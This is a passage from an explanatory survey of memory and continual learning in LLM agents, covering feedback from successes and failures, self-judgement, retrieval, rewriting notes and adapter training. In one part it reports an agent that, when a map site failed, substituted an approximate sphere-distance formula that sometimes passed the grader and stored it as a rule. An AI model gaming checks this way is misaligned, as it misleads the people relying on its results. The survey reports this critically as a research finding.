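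The agent could search the policy documents in all three conditions. The stateless baseline kept nothing between attempts. In the "experience" condition, the agent was told after each conversation whether it had succeeded. In the "instruction" condition, it also received, after each failure, the correct sequence of actions and a comparison of that sequence with its own.

The agent then wrote its lessons. After a success, it recorded a rule of the form "WHEN this situation THEN this action", choosing the decisive action from a list of the changes it had made. When a failure came with a verified solution, the agent wrote the same kind of rule from the correct actions, and the software blocked it from saving any rule that left out a critical value. When the agent learned only that it had failed, it wrote a warning headed "AVOID" and was instructed not to guess the right action. In later rounds,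 the agent had to search for these rules itself because they were not added to its context automatically.

In the table below, the hold rate is the share of successes that the agent repeated on its next attempt at the same task.

| Model and condition | Mean success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 | – |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
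| Mistral Large, verified solutions | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, verified solutions | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

Verdicts alone raised Mistral's success to 1.6 times the baseline, and verified solutions raised it to 2.6 times. The gain from verdicts is 3.9 points with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 7.2, so it is probably real but could be very small. The researchers skipped the verdicts-only test on Sonnet to save money.

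Without memory, Mistral never solved 84 of the tasks. With verified solutions as feedback, it solved 22 of these at least once, but with verdicts it solved only five. Verdicts mostly made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already solve some of the time, which fits the high hold rate.

Agents often failed tasks even after receiving the correct actions. Mistral had received them after every earlier failure, yet in the last round it solved 23 of the 97 tasks, up from nine in the first. Sonnet solved 48. Mistral still had to search for the rule, recognise that it applied, and carry out the steps while talking to a customer. As with the user preferences that agents stored and then ignored, storing a lesson did not ensure that an agent would act on it.

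The design measures retention more than transfer, because the same tasks appeared four times, although the simulated customer's wording varied. Under score-then-update, only the first round would count, and memory made little difference in that round. Mistral solved six tasks with no memory, five with verdicts and nine with verified solutions. By late in the round, the memory store held many lessons from other tasks, but they evidently didn't help much. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task in this benchmark depends on its own rule. They argue that the agent did more than look up saved answers, partly because the stored rules also helped a different model.

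The feedback in this experiment was never wrong, and each condition ran only once. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. They therefore had a commercial interest in a good result, but they released their data and test software.

### Why a failure teaches less than a success

From the record of a success, an agent can learn a sequence of actions that works, but the record of a failure rules out only one of what may be thousands of sequences that don't. For example, "Do not offer this card to this kind of customer" is a sound lesson, but the agent must still choose among all the remaining cards.

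We can roughly measure the difference in bits, since an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. Mistral solved 6.4% of its attempts at the banking tasks without memory, so to someone who knew only that rate, a failure carried about 0.1 bits and a success about 4. For an agent that nearly always succeeds, a failure carries more information than a success. Bits measure how surprising an outcome is, not how useful, but the calculation suggests that lessons from failure should be worth more to agents that already succeed fairly often.

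Shinn and colleagues found it hard to get an agent to learn from failure on WebShop, where it searches an online shop for a product that fits a request. After four rounds on 100 requests, the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections were unhelpful, so they stopped. The agent needed to try quite different searches, but knowing that one search had failed gave it little indication of what to try instead.

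An agent can learn from its successes alone. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) save the full record of each successful attempt and discard the failures. At every decision in a new task, the agent retrieves the most similar moments from its saved successes and uses them as examples. They leave out failures because the agent would first have to separate the good steps from the bad. On ALFWorld, the text-based household tasks that *Reflexion* also used, success on test tasks rose from 73% to 89%, a bigger improvement than switching to a larger model gave. Success rose from 55% to 64% on a word-combination game and from 75% to 79% on database queries. The agent collected its examples on separate training tasks, so these results show some transfer to new tasks of the same kind, which repeated attempts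 at one task cannot show.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from both successes and failures. Before a task, the system looks up similar past tasks and adds the lessons from them to the agent's instructions. Afterwards, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without access to the correct answer. The system then extracts strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a fuller explanation, worded generally enough to apply to other tasks. On 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

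On the shopping tasks, the system's success rate was 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Agent Workflow Memory, an older method that saves step-by-step procedures, fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it also received failures, probably because a procedure taken from a failed attempt leads the agent to repeat the failure. Even in the system designed to learn from both, most of the improvement came from successes, which added 7.5 points. Failures added another 3.2 points, or about six of the 187 tasks.

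### Finding the step at fault

Credit assignment means working out which step caused a result, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 30-step task is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. A failed attempt will contain, on average, about 1.5 wrong steps and 28.5 right ones. If the agent responds to the failure by changing every step, most of the steps it changes will have been correct.

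Successes have the same problem in a milder form. Sarukkai and colleagues found that some successful attempts led to failures when the agent used them as examples, because they included bad decisions that happened not to matter the first time. They therefore scored each saved attempt τ by what happened when the agent used it later:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ / Σ fᵢ

The sums cover the tasks in which the agent retrieved τ. Here oᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is the number of times the agent retrieved τ during that task. The score doesn't identify bad steps, but it can lead the agent to stop using an example that contains one. It overrates examples that the agent retrieves mainly for easy tasks. With improved selection of examples, success on ALFWorld reached 93%.

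An agent can also narrow down the cause by attempting the same task several times and comparing the attempts. A step that appears in both the successes and the failures probably didn't decide the outcome. When Ouyang and colleagues had an agent make five attempts per shopping task and draw its lessons from the comparison, the success rate of a single randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. This method takes five times as many attempts, and the task must be safe to repeat, as searching a shop is but issuing a refund is not.

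A more detailed record of each step can also make failures easier to diagnose. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe Recuris, a system that logs, at each step, which goals are still open, which stored skills the agent has seen, what it did, how the environment responded, and whether a check confirmed any progress. A second model uses the log to decide which part of the memory system needs repair, which could be a stored skill, the goal tracking, the timing of skill retrieval, or the checks. The model identified the right part 64.8% of the time from this log, compared with 13.0% from the outcome alone.

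Recuris accepts a repair only if it fixes the failed tasks without making results worse on a separate set of tasks. On simulated retail customer service, success rose from 72.4% to 87.9% with Claude Opus 5 and from 58.3% to 76.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But some of that improvement must come from tracking goals during a task, which would help even an agent that learned nothing from its failures.

### Wrong lessons from correct verdicts

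If credit assignment is the main difficulty, an agent should sometimes learn the wrong thing even when every verdict is right. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They retested *ReasoningBank* with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and replaced the language model's judgements with true verdicts. On the 684 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used, the GPT-5-mini agent solved 55.3% without memory, slightly more than the 53.9% reported for *ReasoningBank* with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one attempt per task. Across three runs on WebArena, adding memory raised success by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. When they shuffled the tasks, memory lowered success by 4.5 points.

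In its usual order, WebArena starts with tasks that agents mostly solve and moves on to harder ones, so the memory store fills with lessons from successes first. A deployed agent can't count on getting easier tasks first. Results also varied more between runs when agents used memory. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with it, probably because an early chance success or failure affects the lessons used in all later tasks.

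Some of the agent's lessons were irrelevant or impossible to follow. One task was to "show me something that could alleviate" jaw grinding. The agent was supposed to find a mouthguard in an online shop, but it recommended seeing a dentist. It was correctly told that it had failed, but it concluded that it should collect more details about a patient before giving medical advice, which had nothing to do with the mistake. In other cases, the agent advised its future self to use programming interfaces that didn't exist in its environment, or to ask the user for confirmation when there was no user to answer.

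Success could also mislead the agent. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated the distance between two places with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. This occasionally gave an acceptable answer, so the agent saved the method to memory. The earlier in a run it was saved, the more often the agent retrieved it in later tasks.

Ye and colleagues then showed the model that writes the lessons which of the grader's requirements the agent had met, and gave it error messages from the browser. Its instructions also ruled out programming interfaces and requests for confirmation. In one shuffled order, the agent's success rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% it achieved with no memory. Better information helped, but there was another problem that they could not identify.

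### Can a model judge its own work?

A deployed agent often isn't told whether it succeeded and has to judge for itself. In 2023 the evidence that models could do this was discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. The table shows accuracy after two such rounds, and what happened when the researchers used the correct answer to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

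| Model and test | First answer | After unaided review | Review stopped once correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Unaided review made every result worse. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. The last column shows that the models could produce better answers, but they couldn't tell when an answer was already correct. Huang and colleagues pointed out that several earlier successes, including some in *Reflexion*, had relied on correct answers in this way. They also argued that self-correction should be compared with other methods that use the same amount of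 computation. On the school mathematics, three copies of a model debating over nine responses reached 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

Newer models seem to be better at this. In the comparison by Tu and colleagues, a model did better with its own judgement as feedback than with no feedback on every benchmark in the table above, by one to almost ten points. However, Tu and colleagues reported the best of 20 rounds, which nobody can identify without knowing the answers, whereas Huang and colleagues reported fixed rounds. Choosing the best round raises the scores in both columns, so the difference between them still favours self-judgement. But a deployed model has to decide when to stop, so it would score lower.

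The improvement also depends on how well the model can do the task in the first place. Tu and colleagues measured it as a share of the room left for improvement,

Δ = (best score − first score) / (1 − first score)

and found that models with higher first scores tended to have a higher Δ. The correlation averaged 0.50 across benchmarks, ranging from 0.24 on OmniMath to 0.97 on LiveBench programming, though with only eight models these figures are imprecise. An experiment in which models judged each other's work fits the same pattern. On AIME, feedback from GPT-5 was as useful to GPT-5 mini as true verdicts were. On the harder OmniMath, GPT-5 reached 82.8% with true verdicts but only 74.5% with feedback from GPT-5 mini, which could not solve enough of the problems to be a good judge of them.

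On BrowseComp-Plus, where a model has to find obscure facts by searching a collection of documents, most models scored lower with their own feedback than with none. A model can recheck a calculation, but it can't tell whether an unfamiliar fact is true by rereading its answer. Much of a deployed agent's work also depends on unfamiliar facts, such as a company's internal rules, which were not in the model's training data.

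Letting the model write its own tests is a partial remedy that depends on the quality of the tests. On one set of Python problems, Shinn and colleagues found that 1.4% of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests were wrong, and *Reflexion* raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On another set, 16.3% were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. When a wrong program passed, the agent stopped revising it too early. A test that fails a correct program is less harmful, because the agent may notice on reflection that the test is wrong.

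### When the verdict is wrong

As an extreme case, Tu and colleagues gave each model the same feedback after every attempt, telling some models that their answer was correct and others that it was incorrect.

| Model and test | Own judgement | Always "correct" | Always "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, AIME 2025 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| o4-mini, AIME 2025 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, GPQA Diamond | 79.9 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
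| o4-mini, GPQA Diamond | 78.8 | 75.8 | 72.7 |

GPT-5 mini lost little, while o4-mini lost up to 18 points. In mathematics, constant approval lowered scores more than constant rejection, presumably because a model rechecks its work only when its answer is rejected. On the multiple-choice questions, constant rejection was worse for o4-mini, as one would expect if it kept abandoning correct options. These figures too come from the best of 20 rounds, so they probably understate the harm.

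In *ReasoningBank*, a wrong verdict has longer-lasting consequences because the verdict determines which lesson the agent stores. The language model that judged the shopping tasks agreed with the true result 72.7% of the time, so more than a quarter of the attempts went into memory under the wrong label. To test the effect of such errors, Ouyang and colleagues randomly flipped a share of the true verdicts. The agent's success rate was similar when 70% to 90% of the verdicts were correct, and highest when all of them were.

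Random labeling errors are easier for an agent to tolerate than consistent ones. If the judge mislabels one attempt in four by chance, the agent will usually also see correct labels for similar tasks. But a real judge may make the same mistake every time, for instance by approving any refund that the agent describes confidently, whether or not the money was sent. The agent would then repeatedly store the same false lesson, and each copy would seem to confirm the others.

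## Storing, retrieving and revising experience

A lesson is useful only if the agent recalls it during a relevant task. The furniture shop's agent has to decide that the prefix "L-" is worth noting, write the note, find it when another old order comes up, and follow it. Later, the agent or its operator has to correct the note if it was wrong, and delete it once the shop has moved its old orders. Any of these steps can fail while the others work, so a full memory store is weak evidence that an agent has learned.

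### Deciding what to write down

An agent has to decide what to record before it knows what its later tasks will be. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments on how Claude models make that decision. One experiment used database questions from *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark by Asawa and colleagues. After answering each question, the model received the correct answer and could write to a memory folder. Every question started a new session, and only the folder carried over.

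The models' notes differed considerably, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about its mistakes. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections for the wrong ones. Opus 5 was the first to turn its mistakes into tested rules. Most of its entries contained a rule, the reasons for believing it, earlier answers, and warnings about pitfalls.

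Park (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, reports that memory raised average scores from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5, from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5, and from 0.564 to roughly 0.82 for Opus 5. The two newer models gained less only because they scored higher without memory, and all three scored about the same with it.

Anthropic also varied the instructions. For Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, it was enough to mention that a memory folder existed. When instructed to record only failures, both models lost most of the benefit of memory, which fits the earlier evidence that agents learn more from successes. Sonnet 4.6 needed more help because more than half the time it answered without reading its notes first. Instructing it to read them and then test its guesses nearly doubled its score. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that kind of improvement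 for an older model, from 0.364 to 0.641. The results of a memory system test therefore depend partly on whether the model uses the memory.

Two Claude models kept very different notes while playing Pokémon Red, a video game in which the player explores a large map and collects badges that mark progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had won one badge and written 413 files in 225 folders, including a file for every battle, item and character it met. The much newer Claude Fable 5 had won four badges and had nine files in two folders, plus a summary file.

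Sonnet 3.7's records kept going out of date because the state of the game changed constantly, and it spent more and more time managing them. After starting a fourth main memory folder, it created six files and deleted nine over the next 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 recorded plans, routes and rules that it would otherwise have had to work out again, but not its money or position, which the screen shows on every turn.

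This doesn't show that few notes are better than many, because the two players were different models, and Fable 5 would presumably have played better with any notes. Its rules weren't all well founded, either. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded on the next try. It recorded the new timing as a rule, though the eighth attempt might have worked without the change.

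### The form of a stored experience

After the lamp refund, the shop's agent could store what it learned in several forms.

| Form | What the agent would keep | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | The log of all eight calls | Search over past transcripts |
| Extracted fact | "Orders from before March need the prefix L-" | Mem0 |
| Workflow | "Add L- to {order number}, look up the order, issue the refund" | Agent Workflow Memory |
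| Playbook entry | The rule, with counts of how often it helped or misled | ACE |
| Executable skill | A script that adds the prefix, with instructions on when to run it | Memento-Skills |

A raw log keeps every detail, but it is long, and the agent must work out the lesson again each time it reads it. Mem0 uses a language model to extract short facts from a conversation and compare each one with similar stored facts. The model then adds the new fact, updates or deletes an old one, or changes nothing. A workflow replaces the details of one case with placeholders, so that steps for a lamp also work for a chair. With a script, the agent can apply the lesson without having to interpret it, but the script breaks if the shop changes its software, whereas an agent might still adapt a written rule.

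*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared several forms on the same tasks. In an ARC puzzle, a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another, and the solver has to infer the rule from examples. The agent received eight versions of each of 25 puzzles, spread over a stream of 200. Every version had a fresh input, so the agent could reuse a remembered rule but not a remembered answer. It received one penalty point for each wrong answer and one for each worked example it requested, with at most eight of each. An unsolved puzzle counted as the full 16 penalty points.

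After the stream, they froze each agent's memory and tested it on 100 new versions of the same puzzles. They measured the share of spending that memory saved,

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

where U is the average spending with memory and U₀ is that of the stateless baseline. An agent that learned nothing scores about 0, and one that solved every returning puzzle without paying anything would score 1. They ran two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

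| What the agent kept | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, replayed automatically | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| One tested program per puzzle, run automatically | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Whatever it chose to note | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Notes, with advice to write, test and reuse programs | 0.03 | 0.74 |

In the first two rows, ordinary code handled storage and retrieval, and a program that had reproduced the examples helped far more than the examples themselves. The last two rows used prime-agent, a general-purpose harness in which the model manages its own notes. Without expert advice, neither model did as well as the code that replayed old examples. With expert advice, GLM came close to the automatic program library, so the harness could store what the model needed.

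ARC puzzles suit programs unusually well because a rule for transforming grids is easy to code and to test against examples, unlike an instruction such as "Be more patient with customers who have complained before." On 100 puzzles the agents had never seen, none of the note-taking methods saved a measurable amount. The program library didn't either, because a program for one puzzle does not solve another. Training an adapter for Qwen to imitate GLM's moves saved 0.29 on the unseen puzzles.

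### Retrieval changes the policy

A large store won't fit into the context, so a retriever has to select from it. *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives a formula for how this selection affects behaviour:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

Here s is the current situation, such as the customer's request and the results of the calls so far, and a is a possible next action. M is the memory store, and c is one item in it. The retriever chooses item c with probability μ(c | s, M), and the model then takes action a with probability p(a | s, c). Multiplying these two probabilities for each item and adding up the results gives the overall probability of the action, π(a | s, M). If the retriever selects several items at once, c stands for the whole selection.

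Only p depends on the language model, which is frozen, but the agent can still change its behaviour by changing the contents of M or how μ selects from them.

Suppose a customer of the furniture shop writes that the website can't find the order number for a table bought in February. The store holds two notes:

- c₁: "Orders from before March need the prefix L-."
- c₂: "If a lookup fails, ask the customer to check the order number."

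Let a be the correct action, looking up the order with the prefix. The model takes it with probability 0.9 after reading c₁ and 0.1 after reading c₂. The customer's message has more words in common with c₂, so a retriever that goes by similar wording picks c₂ 70% of the time. The agent then does the right thing with probability

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

A better retriever picks c₁ 90% of the time, which gives

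0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The model and the notes are the same in both cases. Even a perfect retriever could reach only 0.9, because the model sometimes reads the right note and doesn't follow it. The same problem occurs with user corrections, when agents recall a rule but still break it.

Most systems retrieve notes by similarity, which is a poor guide to whether a note will help. The Memento system instead trains its retriever, called a router, to predict which skills are likely to succeed and favour them. A few hundred real tasks are too few to try out thousands of skills, so a language model invents training requests for each skill, including misleading ones that seem to fit the skill but need a different one. Only the language model is frozen, because the developers train the router's weights.

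Under standard assumptions such as bounded rewards, the underlying procedure provably converges to the best retrieval policy for a given model and way of writing notes. That policy may still be a bad one, for instance if nobody stored the note about the prefix.

### When the right note doesn't arrive

Retrieval can fail for a much more basic reason than subtle differences in wording. Lenton and colleagues examined why GLM saved so little when it managed its own notes. They found that it had written down a rule for every puzzle, but prime-agent showed it only six entries at a time and selected them before it had information about which puzzle was coming. GLM received the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle returned.

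That is 26%, close to the 24% expected from choosing six rules at random if the store had held exactly one for each of the 25 puzzles. The retriever had left out s, the current situation in the formula, so it could do little better than chance however good the notes were.

Lenton and colleagues found a different fault in each of three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna. The prime-agent harness kept a note for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, which the agent never did. The hermes-agent harness loaded its stored skills every time, but they contained general advice that did not affect spending. The openclaw harness never moved anything into its long-term memory. Asking the agents to save as much as possible helped only prime-agent, which then saved 0.42. With explicit advice about programs, all three saved between 0.62 and 0.72.

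These results come from one unusual domain, and some of prime-agent's built-in skills, including one for refining its memory, failed to load during the runs. The first author works for a company that builds agent systems, although none of the three harnesses is its product. But the faults are easy to overlook in any domain, because an operator who opens the memory folder will see many sensible notes.

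Good notes and working retrieval may not be enough for a weak model. In another experiment, GLM played the whole stream and left more than a hundred notes and files for Qwen, but Qwen saved only 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Qwen saved 0.34 when both models had the expert advice, which led GLM to write programs and instructed Qwen to run them.

### Is it worth processing the history at all?

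Every form except raw history requires a language model to summarise, extract or rewrite, which takes computation and may lose information. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the benefits justify this processing. It compared eleven dedicated memory systems with a simple version of retrieval-augmented generation, which cuts the raw history into chunks and fetches those most similar to the question. Each system answered questions about long records of past conversations, with a comparable amount of text to read.

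The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-5.6 Luna. The best memory system is a different one for each test.

| What the model could read | LongMemEval | PersonaMem | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.6 | 28.5 | 8.5 |
| The entire history | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Raw chunks, one round of search | 82.0 | 45.1 | 29.9 |
| Raw chunks, two rounds of search | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
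| Best of eleven memory systems | 84.0 | 45.9 | 38.4 |

Across three models and three tests, the memory systems beat the two-round search in only nine of 99 comparisons, and never by more than four points. They beat a single round of search in 22 comparisons. They also cost substantially more to run.

The averages don't show that the memory systems answered some questions simple search got wrong, often by combining or condensing scattered information, and missed others it got right. He et al. call the gains the "memory benefit" and the losses the "memory tax". On MINT-Eval, where more questions require combining evidence, the best memory system beat both kinds of search but did not beat a model that read the whole history.

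The researchers traced individual facts through the systems to find out where the performance losses came from. PlugMem, which organises memories as a graph, kept 79.6% of the sampled facts intact. MemoryOS kept 98.4% intact and still did worse than two-round search in eight of nine comparisons, so lost facts can't be the whole explanation. Processing may also split a fact across several notes, mix it with unrelated facts or rephrase it until it no longer resembles the question. Changing the model that reads the memory also affected many of the systems more than it affected simple search, which matters to operators who expect to upgrade the model but keep the stored memories.

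He and colleagues caution that some of these tests favour search. On several benchmarks, a crude method that matches rare keywords answers more than half of the questions. The answer to a question such as "which hotel did I book?" is somewhere in the record, whereas an agent's lessons, such as the rule about the prefix, often have to be inferred from several attempts. The results are therefore better evidence against complicated systems for recalling facts than against writing down lessons. Anyone who proposes a memory system should still have to show that it beats searching the raw logs.

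### Rewriting without losing detail

Having a model periodically rewrite an agent's accumulated notes keeps them manageable, but it can leave the agent less accurate than it would be with no notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on the AppWorld benchmark of an earlier method that rewrote the agent's entire memory after every task. After 60 steps, the memory contained 18,282 tokens, or word fragments, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, compared with 63.7% for an agent with no memory.

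An agent that repeatedly rewrites its stored notes can lose most of their detail, which is called "context collapse". A milder problem, "brevity bias", is that automatic rewriting tends towards short, generic advice. One optimiser for writing software tests kept producing instructions like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which are too vague to be much help.

The collapse is a single incident with one method, though Lenton and colleagues mention a later study on generated ARC-style puzzles in which a memory that the model kept rewriting helped at first and then got worse. In the incident, the full memory had raised the agent's score by only three points, but the collapse lowered it by nearly ten. The agent therefore did worse with the remaining 122 tokens than with no notes at all.

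Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative, ACE, which keeps a playbook of separate entries and never rewrites the whole memory. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counts of how often the entry has helped or harmed.

1. The Generator, a language model, attempts a task with the playbook in its context and points out which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons from what worked and what didn't. It can revise them over several rounds.
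3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new or changed entries, called a delta.
4. Ordinary code merges the delta into the playbook. It appends new entries and updates existing ones in place, so no model gets the chance to rephrase the rest.
5. To limit repetition, the program compares entries by meaning and removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook no longer fits into the context.

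In the shop, the prefix rule might be entry 12. A failed lookup for a furniture set could lead to a new entry 13, about orders with several items, while entry 12 stays unchanged. If the model rewrote all the entries instead, it might merge these two into "check order numbers carefully" and lose the prefix.

ACE raised average scores on AppWorld by up to 17.1 points, from a baseline of 42.4%, using only feedback from running the agent's code. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, filled all three roles, so a stronger teacher can't explain the improvement. One of the two set-ups followed the score-then-update rule. ACE also took 86.9% less time to adapt than the comparison methods, mainly because small edits are quicker to write than complete rewrites.

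The counts of help and harm are less reliable than they look because they depend on the Generator's own labels of which entries mattered, and models are not very good at tracing an outcome to its cause. A harmless entry that is always present in successful attempts could be marked helpful many times, even if it contributed nothing.

Zhang and colleagues argue that language models do better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out what is relevant on their own. Fable 5's success with nine files only partly conflicts with this, because an ACE playbook contains strategies and pieces of code, which stay useful as long as the apps don't change, while most of Sonnet 3.7's 413 files described game events that were no longer relevant. Still, Claude Code's documentation warns that agents follow long instruction files less reliably, and the software automatically loads only the first 200 lines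 or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file. How much detail an agent can use probably depends on the model, and nobody has tested ACE's playbooks and Anthropic's small folders on the same tasks.

### Revising skills

A skill that contains code can break when an agent edits it, so the Memento system tests its edits. A skill is a folder with a written description, prompts and scripts. After each task, a language model judges the answer, and the system updates the skill's success rate,

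U(c) = successes / (successes + failures)

If the answer was wrong, another model reads the whole record and picks the skill that most likely caused the failure. If that skill's success rate is acceptable, the system edits the skill's files, for example by adding a check for the situation that went wrong. If the rate has dropped below a threshold over enough attempts, the system writes a new skill instead. After an edit, the system runs the skill on a test case it invents and restores the old version if the test fails.

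After several rounds, the system was more accurate than a version of it that could not revise its skills, by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA, a benchmark of general office and research tasks, and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These are relative improvements of 26% and 116%, which implies a baseline of only about 18% on Humanity's Last Exam. Skills helped most with new questions when the benchmark had clear subject areas, so that an agent could reuse a skill from one chemistry question on another.

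In these experiments, the judge could compare each answer with the correct one. In deployment, a wrong verdict could add a bad note or even lead the system to edit a script that worked. The test before each change offers limited protection, because a model writes it and it covers only one case.

### Reviewing notes offline

An agent busy with a task may not be well placed to judge what is worth keeping, so Anthropic also has Claude review its notes between sessions, a process it calls "dreaming". Claude compares the notes with the session transcripts, corrects mistakes, merges duplicates and reorganises the rest. According to kenhuangus, a newsletter on AI agents, the version Anthropic offers to developers takes an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions and writes a new store, leaving the original untouched. An operator can compare the two before using the new one.

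In one run of the Pokémon experiments, a wrong note misled Claude about where it was. The player has to cross Mount Moon, a cave system, from west to east. Anyone who drops off a ledge near the western entrance lands back on the earlier route and can't climb up again. Claude wrongly noted that a building it used as a landmark was on the eastern side. So when it left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain, wrote that Mount Moon was done, and fell off the ledge. It concluded from the fall that it had walked too far west. It fell three times in that run, retreated to an earlier town, and never reached the next city.

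Anthropic then ran the review on the folder with the false note. Claude checked the note against the transcripts, found the mistake and corrected the location. With the new note, it walked straight back to the mountain and reached the city. One well-chosen case doesn't show how often a review catches mistakes or introduces new ones. It does show why operators should keep the transcripts, because an agent that has only its notes can check whether they agree with each other but not whether they are true.

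Agents can also use reviews to write new reference material. Anthropic had Claude write a wiki about roughly 350,000 internal files from a software company it had bought, and tested Claude on 25 questions about the files. With the wiki alone, Claude met 13% of the grading criteria after two review sessions and 48% after 128. It met 53% by searching the files without a wiki, more than it did with even the largest wiki alone. With both, it met 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

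For 25 questions, that adds up to half a million tokens, or about 4,000 for each of the 128 sessions that built the wiki. Agents exploring hundreds of thousands of files must have used much more. The wiki would save more tokens than it took to build only if people asked many more questions.

Whether a wiki helps depends on the questions, much as in the experiments on memory systems and simple search. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required facts from several documents, Claude met 87% of the criteria with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where a search of one document could usually find what the graders wanted, the wiki brought no clear improvement. In a third case, the wiki failed as a summary because Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into 68 pages totalling 203 kilobytes.

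Several agents working on one wiki can also damage it. For a simulated company acquisition, agents writing contract terms into the same table overwrote each other's entries. A legal brief based on this wiki contained only 41 of the 57 facts that the graders looked for. Claude then examined the failures and rewrote its own instructions so that each contract had a separate page with a single author and exact quotations. According to Lorica, the new wiki captured all 57 facts. But Claude revised the instructions using failures on the same task that Anthropic used to measure the improvement, so the perfect score doesn't show how well they would work on a different acquisition.

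### Deleting what an agent has learned

Researchers have paid less attention to removing memories than to collecting them, according to a survey of 435 papers cited in *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026). Bronsdon also cites an experiment in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

Deleting a file is fairly easy with Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which keeps notes on the developer's own systems and lets the developer decide how to store them. It is harder to delete everything an agent derived from the file. If a customer asks the furniture shop to erase a conversation, the shop may also have to search for a fact extracted from it, a playbook entry that mentions the customer, and a copy of the memory store from before the last review. When one agent serves many people, what it stored about one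 of them could reach another, a risk that Lenton and colleagues raise but did not measure. Erasing the transcript also removes the only record the agent could later have used to check its remaining notes.

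## Updating weights during deployment

Agents often fail to find or follow their stored notes. An operator with access to the model's weights can instead train the model on the experience. The right action then becomes more likely even when the context contains no note about it.

### Training an adapter on the job

Changing every weight of a large model after each task would be slow and expensive, so most systems train an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

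W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, about 1.6% as many as W. Only B and A change during training. Some methods train even fewer numbers, such as a single vector that shifts the model's output probabilities to suit an unfamiliar interface.

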